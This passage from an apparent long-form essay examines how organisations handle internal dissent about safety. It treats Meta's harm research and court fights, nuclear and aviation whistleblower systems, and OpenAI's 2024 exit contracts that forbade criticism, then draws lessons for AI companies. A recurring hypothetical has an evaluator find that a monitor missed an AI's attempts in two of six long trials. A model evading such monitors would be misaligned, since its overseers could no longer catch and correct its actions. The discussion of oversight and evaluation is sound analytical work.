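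The researchers also proposed that Facebook stop boosting posts that its software expected people to pass along in long chains. Facebook did this for political and health content. In April 2020 staff asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other content. According to an internal summary of the meeting, he would not do so if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, the measure that staff thought was causing the trouble. Zuckerberg had therefore heard the finding, so the subject was not undiscussable in the ordinary sense. But Argyris would have called the result single-loop learning, because staff could win only changes that did little damage to that measure.

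Facebook sometimes acted on its research. Its data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, and in September 2020 the company set the weight of angry reactions in its ranking formula to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active. Facebook responded to the articles by saying that any ranking system will promote some objectionable posts, that it employed teams to limit them, and that political division was older than its formula. Haugen chose which pages to copy, so the pages are not a fair sample of what the company's researchers found.

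### One in three of whom?

Instagram's researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook, which owns Instagram, replied that the figure covered only girls who had already said they had such issues. If 400 of 1,000 girls had body image issues, for example, a third of them would be about 133, or 13 percent of the whole group. Facebook also said that for every one of 12 problems except body image, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram made it better than said Instagram made it worse.

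The studies combined interviews, diaries and surveys, and Facebook pointed out that some of the work relied on only 40 teenagers. The surveys asked teenagers to judge how Instagram had affected them, and had no comparison group of similar teenagers who did not use it. Facebook was right that the surveys could not establish that Instagram caused the harm, but a product team would still have good reason to act on a warning about girls who were already struggling.

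*Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a review of the internal studies, lists 70 recommendations that the researchers made. It closely examines one response, a plan to hide the number of likes on posts, which Facebook and Instagram introduced in 2019 to relieve teenagers' stress. Internal documents suggest that the company also hoped the plan would improve its reputation. According to The Wall Street Journal, staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that a test had not changed users' overall well-being, and Instagram later made hidden likes optional. This case, in which the company studied a popular remedy and found that it did little, is harder to reconcile with the claim that the company suppressed its research.

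### Myanmar

Outsiders gave Facebook its clearest warnings about the worst harm. In August 2017, Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh, and United Nations investigators considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate. Facebook was effectively the internet for many people in Myanmar, and for years posts on the site had described the Rohingya as animals and invaders.

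Reuters (2018), in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, traced warnings about hate speech there to November 2013, when the filmmaker Aela Callan raised the problem with a Facebook vice president. In July 2014, two people died in riots in Mandalay after a false accusation of rape spread on the site. In 2015, David Madden, a technology entrepreneur working in Myanmar, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the site could play the role radio had played in the Rwandan genocide. Early that year, only two of the people reviewing problematic posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote in her memoir *Careless People* (2025) that she had pressed the company for more attention to Myanmar and had little success. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations.

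In April 2018 Zuckerberg told the news site Vox that Facebook's systems had detected and stopped messages inciting violence in Myanmar. Six civil society groups from Myanmar replied in an open letter that they had found and reported the messages themselves, after the messages had spread for days. Zuckerberg apologized. The groups could contradict him because they had sent the reports and did not work for him.

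Facebook banned the head of Myanmar's army in August 2018, a year after the army's campaign began. That November, after commissioning an outside assessment, it admitted that "we weren't doing enough to help prevent our platform from being used" to incite violence. The military organized the killing, and nobody has measured how many people would have lived if Facebook had acted in 2014. But hiring Burmese speakers would have been cheap and quick compared with redesigning a rocket joint. People could raise the danger in Facebook's own offices, but the company did little about it for years, so the problem looks more like futile warnings than silence.

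### Zhang's memo and the civic integrity team

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, found that politicians and governments were using fake accounts and pages to manufacture support. In Honduras the activity benefited the president, and Facebook took about nine months to act after she reported it. It took longer in Azerbaijan. Facebook dismissed her in September 2020, citing poor performance. She said managers had told her to concentrate on her assigned work. On her last day she posted a memo to her colleagues of about 6,600 words, which BuzzFeed News obtained. She wrote "I have blood on my hands" because she had been deciding largely alone which countries to protect.

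Zhang said she turned down a severance payment of about $64,000 because it came with a non-disparagement clause. Facebook said it fundamentally disagreed with her account of its priorities, and one executive answered that fake likes were not among its most urgent threats. That was a reasonable argument, but Zhang's main complaint was that no senior person would take responsibility for the decision. She also objected that the policy staff who dealt with governments had a say in enforcing the rules against those governments, a conflict of interest similar to that of Boeing's certification staff.

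In December 2020, a month after the American presidential election, Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, which worked on elections and political manipulation. Haugen said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest in safety. Facebook said it had merged the team into a larger unit so that it could apply the team's methods to other subjects, such as health. Both accounts could be true, because the staff kept their skills and mostly their jobs but lost a leader whose main task was to argue for their subject.

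### Lawyers in the laboratory

After Haugen's disclosures, Meta tightened its control over internal research. Jason Sattizahn, a researcher there from 2018 to 2024, told a Senate subcommittee that researchers on sensitive subjects had to show a company lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage (*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, 2025). He also said the company closed internal discussion groups and kept reports of harm with outside contractors so that it could deny knowing about them.

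Sattizahn moved to Meta's virtual reality division in 2022. In his first studies there, 44 percent of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks. That figure includes rudeness, which 39 percent reported, but 14 percent reported physical sexual advances. He gave no sample sizes. He said Meta then removed questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also said that when researchers in Germany heard of adults demanding sex acts and nude photographs from children, Meta told him to erase the evidence.

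Sattizahn was one of six current and former employees who made allegations to Congress. Another, Cayce Savage, had led research on youth safety in virtual reality. In the *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she said Meta was uninterested in listening to its users or putting their safety first. Meta said the six had "stitched together" examples to fit a false narrative. It denied that lawyers edited results, and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. It also said privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

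Sattizahn answered these points in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025). He wrote that he and the other five had done many of the 180 studies themselves and had never alleged a complete ban. In the German case, he said, the researchers interviewed a mother who had consented, and they collected nothing that identified her child. If so, Meta's privacy argument looks weak for that interview, although a cautious lawyer might still have preferred to delete the recording. He also wrote that Meta's lawyers told researchers who objected that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes". One told him that if he didn't follow it, he might have to answer publicly for what he found. He took this as a threat, but it also accurately described what can happen to a researcher in a lawsuit. In 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Meta, asking it to respond to allegations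 that it was still retaliating against whistleblowers.

### Four documents and three courts

In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia examined some of this legal advice in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. The advice appeared in chats between Meta researchers from November 2022 to July 2023. Lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work. Of the four documents Williams described, two concerned advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those passages. The third was about blocking or redesigning research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

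Conversations between lawyers and clients are normally confidential, but not if the client uses the advice to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams applied that exception, but she found only probable cause and said that whether Meta had committed misconduct was not a question before her. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

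Two California courts reviewed the same documents and reached the opposite conclusion from Judge Williams. Michael Berman explains the federal court's reasoning in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (2026). Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice, so it had destroyed nothing, and the court ordered it to hand them over. For two of the documents, the researchers had discussed changing a study proposal but did not change it. In July 2026 the District of Columbia's appeal court declined to overturn Williams's ruling, holding that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reported. That standard is hard for an appeal to meet, so the decision does not show that the appeal judges agreed with her.

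The best defence of Meta's lawyers comes from two business groups that sided with Meta in the appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), they argue that lawyers everywhere warn staff about careless writing. An engineer who writes "this is negligence" in her notes has stated a legal conclusion that she isn't qualified to reach, and an opponent may later present her guess as the company's view. The groups add that if courts treat such advice as misconduct, companies may stop asking lawyers for it and censor themselves more crudely.

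They are right about the engineer, because replacing "this is negligence" with "the monitor missed two attempts in six" makes the note more useful to its readers. Removing the two misses, or cancelling the trials, would make it less useful. A company could therefore check whether the decision-maker can still learn what the researcher found after a legal edit. Meta's lawyers may have passed that test in some cases and failed it in others, but the judges' descriptions are too brief to tell.

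The courts had a different question to answer, which was whether evidence had survived for use in a trial. Old drafts on a company server are enough for that, but they are little help to an executive who sees only the final slides. In August 2026 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers came closer to the practical issue when she said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and therefore not confidential, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She also doubted whether Sattizahn's virtual reality research was relevant to her case, which concerned Facebook and Instagram.

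### The study of leaving Facebook

Meta had halted research with unwelcome findings before Haugen left, according to a court filing by school districts suing the company. The filing, covered in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), describes Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta scientists and the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The school districts allege that Meta called off further work and internally blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, while a staff member insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

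Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The concern is reasonable, because people know whether they have left Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But outside economists faced the same problem and still published their results. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of users to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being, so Meta's result would not have shocked specialists. Meta's own researchers could have run a longer study to separate the effect of leaving Facebook from the effect of expecting to feel better, but if the filing is accurate, the company chose not to.

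### Juries and a settlement

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their products as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that Meta had lost a case in New Mexico a day earlier. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million award, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta appealed in July.

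A larger trial opened in August in Oakland, where four states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about risks to children. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that Instagram's attitude to users under 13 was "Don't ask, don't tell", as Barbara Ortutay reported in *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach* (2026). He also testified that internal studies had found that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta publicly admitted. Meta rejected the states' claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety.

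In the trial's second week, before the jury reached a verdict, Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years while still denying the allegations, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The company had made about $16 billion in profit in the previous quarter. Meta also agreed to stop showing minors the number of likes on posts, the change that had no overall effect on well-being in its own test.

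### The price of finding out

A general counsel at another company could conclude from these cases that it is legally safer not to study harm. The states used Meta's internal studies against it, and a competitor that had never studied the question would have had fewer such documents to hand over. A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive to avoid this research can be.

Suppose a study costs k and has probability p of finding a harm. If it finds one, the firm can fix the product and save b in lost customers and future claims, but the written record adds L to what it must pay for harm already done. On money alone, the firm will run the study only if

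p(b − L) > k.

For society as a whole, L is a transfer from the firm to the people it harmed, so it cancels out. The fix also spares users further harm worth h. The study is therefore worth running if

p(b + h) > k.

Suppose the study costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding a harm, and that b is $40 million, L is $100 million and h is $200 million. On average, the firm would lose $19 million by running the study, while society would gain $71 million.

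Meta kept studying teenagers for years, so money was not its only consideration. The calculation also treats L as fixed, when it depends on how the firm responds to what it finds. Records showing that the firm knew of a harm and did nothing are damaging in court, but they may help if they show that it fixed the harm promptly. The incentive not to look is therefore strongest where the firm suspects it would not want to fix what it found, for instance because the fix would reduce the time users spend on the product.

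Shielding internal research from lawsuits would reduce L, but it would also deprive injured people of evidence. Courts could instead make a firm pay an extra N if it had good reason to study a harm, chose not to, and the harm later came to light. The firm would then run the study whenever p(b + N − L) > k. In the example, N would have to exceed about $63 million. A court would still have to establish what the firm had reason to suspect, which is difficult without written records.

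The settlement takes a third approach, which is to have an outsider examine the company. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must engage an independent auditor with wide access to information and the right to take concerns to the states' attorneys general. Meta cannot keep information from the auditor as easily as it could cancel a survey, and the auditor does not depend for promotion on the managers whose products it examines. But the auditor's task is to check compliance with the settlement, which covers Facebook and Instagram, so a researcher who wanted to restore the questions about psychological harm to a virtual reality survey would still need Meta's permission.

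## Nuclear power and aviation: systems built to let staff object

Meta's researchers needed the company's permission to study whether its products did harm, but workers at an American nuclear plant need no permission to take a safety concern to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plant. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can report the mistake to NASA and often avoid a penalty by doing so. Regulators in both industries accepted that people keep quiet when the personal consequences of speaking up are too severe, and they wrote rules to reduce those consequences.

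### What nuclear workers are promised

Federal law forbids employers in the nuclear industry from punishing workers for raising safety concerns. Two agencies enforce the ban, according to Congress's audit office (GAO, 1997). Workers can seek reinstatement or back pay through the Department of Labor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine the employer or suspend its license under its own rule, 10 CFR 50.7. The NRC (2007) clarified that it could also fine contractors.

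Employers must post a notice of these rights where workers will see it on their way to or from work, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). A companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Employee protection*, also bars employers from using an employment contract or a legal settlement to discourage anyone from talking to the NRC. But a worker who has raised a concern can still be fired for other reasons, so these cases tend to depend on a manager's motive, which is hard to prove.

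In May 1996 the NRC's policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) warned that the mere belief that a colleague had suffered for speaking up could have a chilling effect on other workers. The commissioners therefore expected workers to "feel free" to raise concerns as well as to be free to do so. They encouraged companies to let workers take concerns to someone other than their line manager and to tell them promptly what became of their reports.

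The commissioners also suggested a "holding period", in which a company keeps paying a worker who alleges retaliation until the dispute is settled. This is clever because colleagues draw their conclusions long before a court rules. But it was voluntary, like most of the policy. Industry commenters had objected to several proposals as too prescriptive, and the commissioners imposed no new requirements. They admitted that their measures would not "remove all personal cost".

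The NRC can act when workers are afraid to speak up, without first proving that anyone retaliated. In March 2016 it sent the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee a "chilled work environment letter". According to TVA OIG's *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight*, a summary by the inspector general of the plant's owner, the NRC had concluded that operators did not think they could raise safety concerns freely. The plant had to address that perception. A letter is a mild measure, though, and the agency has hesitated to go further. NRC staff drafted standard warning signs that workers are afraid, with remedies the NRC could order, but in its 2005 guidance on the subject the NRC told companies that they did not have to do anything in response.

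### Millstone and Davis-Besse

A plant's owner has reason to take such a letter seriously because the NRC can keep a reactor shut. It did so at Millstone in Connecticut, where an engineer, George Galatis, had found that the plant was moving all of a reactor's hot fuel into a storage pool at once, which its safety analysis did not allow for. He spent about two years pressing his managers and then went to the NRC, where he learned that officials had known of the practice for years. *Time* put his story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three of Millstone's reactors were out of service.

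An NRC review found that the plant had been intolerant of dissenting views for years. In October 1996 the agency ordered the owner, Northeast Utilities, to write a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and to hire an outside organization, approved by the NRC, to oversee the plan. The overseers interviewed staff and reported in public. In 1997 the company dismissed two contractors who had raised concerns, and the overseers faulted the decision. The company then had a board of executives review disciplinary actions before they took effect. The NRC lifted the order in 1999. By then, two of the reactors had restarted or were about to, and the third never ran again.

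The board of executives was perhaps the best idea to come out of Millstone, because it made managers justify a dismissal before colleagues heard about it. But Millstone is weak evidence that the ordinary rules work. The ban on retaliation was in force throughout Galatis's struggle, and the NRC imposed its order only after a national magazine had embarrassed both the agency and the company.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had all these rules and the example of Millstone. In March 2002, workers there found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid from leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. For years, staff had seen rust-colored deposits on the lid and written reports about them, and fine rust had clogged the radiation monitors' filters so badly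 that workers were changing them every other day. The owner, FirstEnergy, put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, and managers closed reports although the deposits were still there.

At Davis-Besse, the right to speak was of limited use because people reported what they saw and the company grew used to it. This was closer to Vaughan's normalization of deviance than to silence. The NRC also failed, because its staff drafted an order in late 2001 to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but its managers let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that a wish to spare FirstEnergy expense had strongly influenced the decision.

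The legal aftermath shows how hard it can be to tell a whistleblower from a culprit. FirstEnergy fired Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer responsible for the reactor's cooling system, who said he was being punished for having pressed for a proper cleaning of the lid. In 2008 a jury convicted him of helping to conceal the lid's condition from the NRC.

### How the regulator's own staff can object

The NRC's engineers also need a way to dispute their managers' safety claims. While a document is still in draft, they can file a "non-concurrence". Once the agency has settled its position, they can file a "differing professional opinion". NRC (2023) set out the second procedure in a directive, which works as follows:

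1. An employee or contractor who has failed to settle the matter informally files a written statement. It identifies the agency's position, explains what is wrong with it and describes what could happen if nothing changes. The filer can suggest reviewers.
2. A filer who wants to stay hidden can ask a manager to file in her place and pass messages back and forth. The program does not accept reports from people whose identity nobody knows.
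3. The program's manager screens the case and may try to broker an agreement.
4. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. One comes from the filer's list. The filer's boss, and that boss's boss, cannot chair it.
5. The panel agrees with the filer on a summary of the issues, investigates them and writes a report. It should ignore the filer's motives and qualifications.
6. The head of the responsible office, or a deputy, decides and gives the filer written reasons. The panel's advice is not binding.
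7. An employee can appeal to the agency's top executive or, in some cases, to the commissioners. A contractor cannot appeal.
8. The agency lists closed cases on an internal website and normally keeps the files for 30 years. A filer can ask for public release, with her name removed if she wishes, but managers decide what to publish.

The agreed summary in step five is a valuable protection because it keeps an NRC filer's objection on the record in words she has accepted. By contrast, Thiokol's engineers had put their case against launching Challenger on charts, but the final recommendation their managers sent to NASA did not mention that they still objected. Step six is weaker, because the person who decides usually runs the office that produced the disputed document. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* adds that a filer who can name only one of three panel members will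 never have a majority on her side.

The procedure has also been slow. According to NRC records, an engineer filed an objection on 6 October 2008 to the agency's plan for closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris would block emergency cooling pumps. The panel reported the following March, the decision came in late May, and the case was on appeal by July.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for decisions on staff's differing views from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Staff assigned to a case will now work on nothing else until they finish it. Two trials of the faster process, both on non-concurrences, averaged 7.5 business days, compared with 59 in the past. Mike King, the agency's head of operations, said that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant".

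Quick answers should make filing feel less futile, since people who wait most of a year for a reply may not bother to file again. But the NRC will now first rank each case by safety significance and give the less significant ones fewer resources. A filer may be arguing that the agency has underestimated how significant something is, and the people who rank her case could repeat that mistake.

A recorded objection can inform a decision without changing it, as a recent NRC dispute shows. When NRC staff proposed cutting routine inspections of reactors, they told the commissioners in their paper that a colleague had filed a non-concurrence about how inspectors would screen out minor findings. The commissioners still approved the changes, including the new screening criteria, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Together with related measures, the changes reduce routine inspection hours by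 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The objector may have been wrong, but the commissioners knew of the objection when they voted, unlike the officials who launched Challenger without knowing of Thiokol's.

### Did the people who filed suffer for it?

Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covered a survey of NRC employees who had formally objected. Three-quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25 percent thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32 percent said the agency had fully considered their views.

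About ten people a year or fewer use these procedures, by King's count, so such percentages can rest on a few answers. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes a further study of the problem by the agency's enforcement office, with the filers' results blacked out. Dave Lochbaum obtained an uncensored page on differing professional opinions and worked out, in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), that about nine people had answered the first survey and possibly only one the second.

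The best evidence comes from the inspector general, who in 2010 checked filers' complaints against their performance ratings. In several instances, the rating had fallen right after the person filed a non-concurrence. The inspector general could not show that the filing was the reason. A lower rating would look the same in the file whether the manager resented the objection or had noticed poor work.

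Surveys of the whole NRC staff are more encouraging. The share who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45 percent in 1998 to 77 percent in 2015, although it had barely changed since 2009. In 2015, about 15 percent said they would not use the formal procedures, and 82 percent of those, or roughly one employee in eight overall, gave fear of the consequences as a reason. Around a third thought that filing would harm a career, and about half did not know.

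The study concluded that the data did not prove that reprisal was pervasive or that the agency had a chilled work environment. Lochbaum, then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, answered that the NRC defines a chilling effect by what people perceive and had intervened at plants where smaller groups were afraid. His argument was stronger, because a regulator that accepts operators' perceptions as proof of a problem at Watts Bar cannot easily ask for more when its own engineers feel afraid.

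The NRC's staff also had weaker legal protection than the workers they regulate. Department of Labor guidance indicated that the department probably could not investigate complaints against a federal agency under the nuclear whistleblower law. The NRC's harassment policy did not cover people harassed for disagreeing. By 2023 the NRC had a separate procedure for complaints of retaliation for raising safety concerns.

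### Why pilots write to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a national reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So the FAA paid NASA to receive the reports, because NASA knew aviation and had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

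The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and post it back without keeping a copy, so the reporter holds the only proof of who wrote the report. Before a report enters the public database, the analysts remove the names of people and airlines and replace the exact date and time with the month and a six-hour block.

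The pilot can use that strip to avoid a penalty. If the FAA later finds that she broke a rule, it will record the violation but impose no fine or suspension, provided that she reported to NASA within ten days, did not act deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA has also barred itself from using the reports as evidence. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them, with names attached, to the authorities. The pilot is protected only from FAA penalties, so an airline that learns of a mistake another way can still discipline her.

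NASA's program receives about 100,000 reports in a typical year. Self-interest may explain much of this success, since a pilot who has just strayed from her assigned altitude benefits from filing a report that evening. Nobody knows how many similar events go unreported, so the reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is. NASA can send warnings, but it cannot order the FAA or a manufacturer to act.

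The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of that last weakness. In November 2018, between the two crashes, a MAX captain used the system to report that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The report reached the database and nobody punished the captain, but the MAX kept flying until after the second crash in March 2019.

### What an AI developer could copy

NASA's method of hiding names would not work well inside an AI company. A pilot who reports a misread instruction could be any of thousands, but an evaluator may be identifiable from her finding. Suppose the evaluator who found that a monitor had missed attempts in two of six day-long trials works at a company with 3,000 employees. Perhaps 60 of them evaluate models and six of those test monitors, but only she ran day-long trials. An analyst could protect her only by deleting the length of the trials,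 which would remove her finding.

The promise of immunity is also hard to transfer to AI companies. The FAA could waive its own penalties, but an AI evaluator mostly fears her employer, and no outside agency can stop it from giving her a bad review or no longer inviting her to meetings. A company could offer a more limited immunity itself by promising not to discipline anyone who reports her own mistake within ten days. This would bring in reports of botched tests and skipped checks, but it would do less for someone who has made no mistake and thinks the release memo is wrong.

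For her, the NRC's procedure is the better model because it does not depend on concealing her identity. A company could require every release memo to list unresolved objections in words the objectors accept, with a written answer to each. It would not need a regulator's permission, and it could keep the file internal, as the NRC does with many of its own, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason not to try. Lawyers may still resist, because Meta's experience suggests how such a file might look in court. Someone other than her managers would also have to decide her pay and assignments. Boeing's Speak Up failed to provide this independence, NASA's technical authority was an attempt to provide it, and AI companies' own channels need it too.

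AI developers face no regulator with the kind of power the NRC has over a plant. No American agency licenses AI models, so none can bar a developer from releasing them until its staff are no longer afraid to raise concerns. Nuclear sites run for the Department of Energy give some idea of what happens without a separate regulator, because the department both hires the contractors and oversees how they treat their staff. The department's own officials told GAO (2016) about cases in which intimidating workers had little or no consequence. A subcontractor had lost its contract after reporting safety concerns, and one employee had allegedly lost her job for cooperating with GAO.

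Even a licensing regulator can lose some of its independence. Camacho (2026), in *How The NRC Lost Its Independence*, reported that President Trump had fired a Democratic commissioner and required a White House review of all the NRC's draft rules. The administration says its changes will cut red tape and speed up construction. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports a faster NRC but warns against damaging public confidence in its independence. An engineer with concerns about a new reactor may wonder whether the NRC is still free to act on them if she reports them.

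A more basic objection is that none of these parts will work if a company merely adds them to its existing organization. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drew lessons for AI from Challenger, Chernobyl and other disasters. (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy.) They warn against treating safety culture like an operating system that engineers can install. They argue that an "official dissident" who lacks independence, information, protection or influence can make matters worse, because the company then appears to have examined a risk when it has not. They cite experiments in which people assigned to play devil's advocate had little effect when others knew it was an exercise.

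The paper synthesizes old cases and has no new data on AI companies. It also dismisses talk of apocalyptic AI as a distraction, which many AI company staff would dispute, but its argument about dissent does not depend on that. Davis-Besse supports that argument, since the plant had the posters, the reporting system and the legal rights. The paper is more optimistic about the job market and suggests that experts can leave for a firm that takes safety seriously. That works less well when only a few firms build the most advanced models and a reputation as a troublemaker can spread between them.

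Kroll and colleagues focus on whether a company has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive. Their example is the "error budget" that Google and other firms use to keep online services running. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, the service can fail for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has reached that limit, engineers can hold back new features until the service is stable. Executives can overrule them, but must then explain the decision in a written review.

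An AI company could do the same with its monitor by deciding before any trial that a single miss in a day-long run will postpone the release. The evaluator would then only have to report the number of misses, and a release manager who wanted to go ahead anyway would have to ask for an exception.

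## OpenAI in 2024: exit contracts that forbade criticism

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI gave up the practice within a week of the first news report about it. It had no regulator like the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which bars nuclear employers from using employment contracts to discourage anyone from talking to the commission.

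### What people signed when they left

In that report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) wrote that the exit agreement forbade former employees to criticize OpenAI for the rest of their lives. A confidentiality agreement stops former employees from revealing what only insiders know, but this clause also barred criticism based on public information, such as a press release.

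Like many startups, OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity that vests over time, and employees think of vested equity as theirs. But according to Piper's second article for Vox, a letter in the exit papers said that departing employees had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep their vested equity. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue. OpenAI's version also contained the ban on criticism, and employees who signed it received nothing beyond the equity they had already earned.

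In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days rather than 60. When one person asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Beth Barnes, whose comments are collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, left OpenAI and founded METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. She later learned from lawyers that the agreement she had signed was probably unenforceable, but someone with a week to decide and no lawyer could hardly have counted on that.

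One former employee found a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then changed its threat. If he still refused, it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash. He would own the equity but might never be able to sell it. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell. They also let OpenAI reduce any dismissed employee's vested equity to zero.

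### The clause about the clause

Former employees who signed the agreement would have broken it even by acknowledging that it existed. This was Argyris's fourth rule, which makes the silence itself undiscussable. People in the companies he studied followed the rule because asking felt awkward or dangerous, but OpenAI wrote it into a contract with a financial penalty. The exit papers also contradicted what Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had told Piper in 2019. He said the company wanted broad input on its work, but the papers silenced the people best informed to give it.

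Suppose 20 people leave a company's safety teams in a year, and eight of them seriously doubt its tests. If their exit contracts banned only criticism, those eight could say that they had signed something and couldn't comment, and outsiders would know not to take their silence as approval. If the contracts also banned mentioning the ban, outsiders would see 20 people leave without complaint and couldn't tell which of them had doubts.

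OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from the ban on criticism. He wanted to say so publicly, but noticed that he had also promised not to reveal that the ban existed. He wrote to OpenAI's human resources department, which gave him permission to mention it. He wondered whether other people had stayed quiet for the same reason.

### What refusing cost Daniel Kokotajlo

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He refused to sign the exit contract. In an online discussion, *simeon_c's Shortform*, he estimated that the equity he was giving up was at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI, a group that works on AI whistleblowing, valued the equity at nearly $2 million in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. If both figures are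 about right, refusing would have left the family with roughly $350,000 out of $2.35 million.

A colleague with the same equity and $20 million in other savings would have risked only about 9 percent of her wealth. The clause therefore put the most pressure on people with few assets outside the company. That pressure increased the longer they stayed, because they had more vested equity to lose. People who stay longer also usually know more about the company.

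Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticize OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would say. By refusing to sign, he kept the right to call the company reckless, but the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still prevented him from publishing any test results that might show it.

He eventually kept the equity because OpenAI backed down after the publicity, but he couldn't have known in April that it would. Allan McDonald's career at Thiokol similarly survived because members of Congress put pressure on the company.

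Barnes, however, recalled that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions. She had sold her equity and had assumed that the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. In her view, people held back mostly because of confidentiality agreements, the companies' informal power to make life harder for them or their colleagues, and a wish to be neutral experts. This is one person's recollection, but it fits the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, in which employees feared being labeled negatively more often than they feared formal punishment. Removing the clause may therefore have done less to free people to speak than the publicity suggested.

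### The apology and the release

A day after Piper's first article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. He said he was embarrassed and "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

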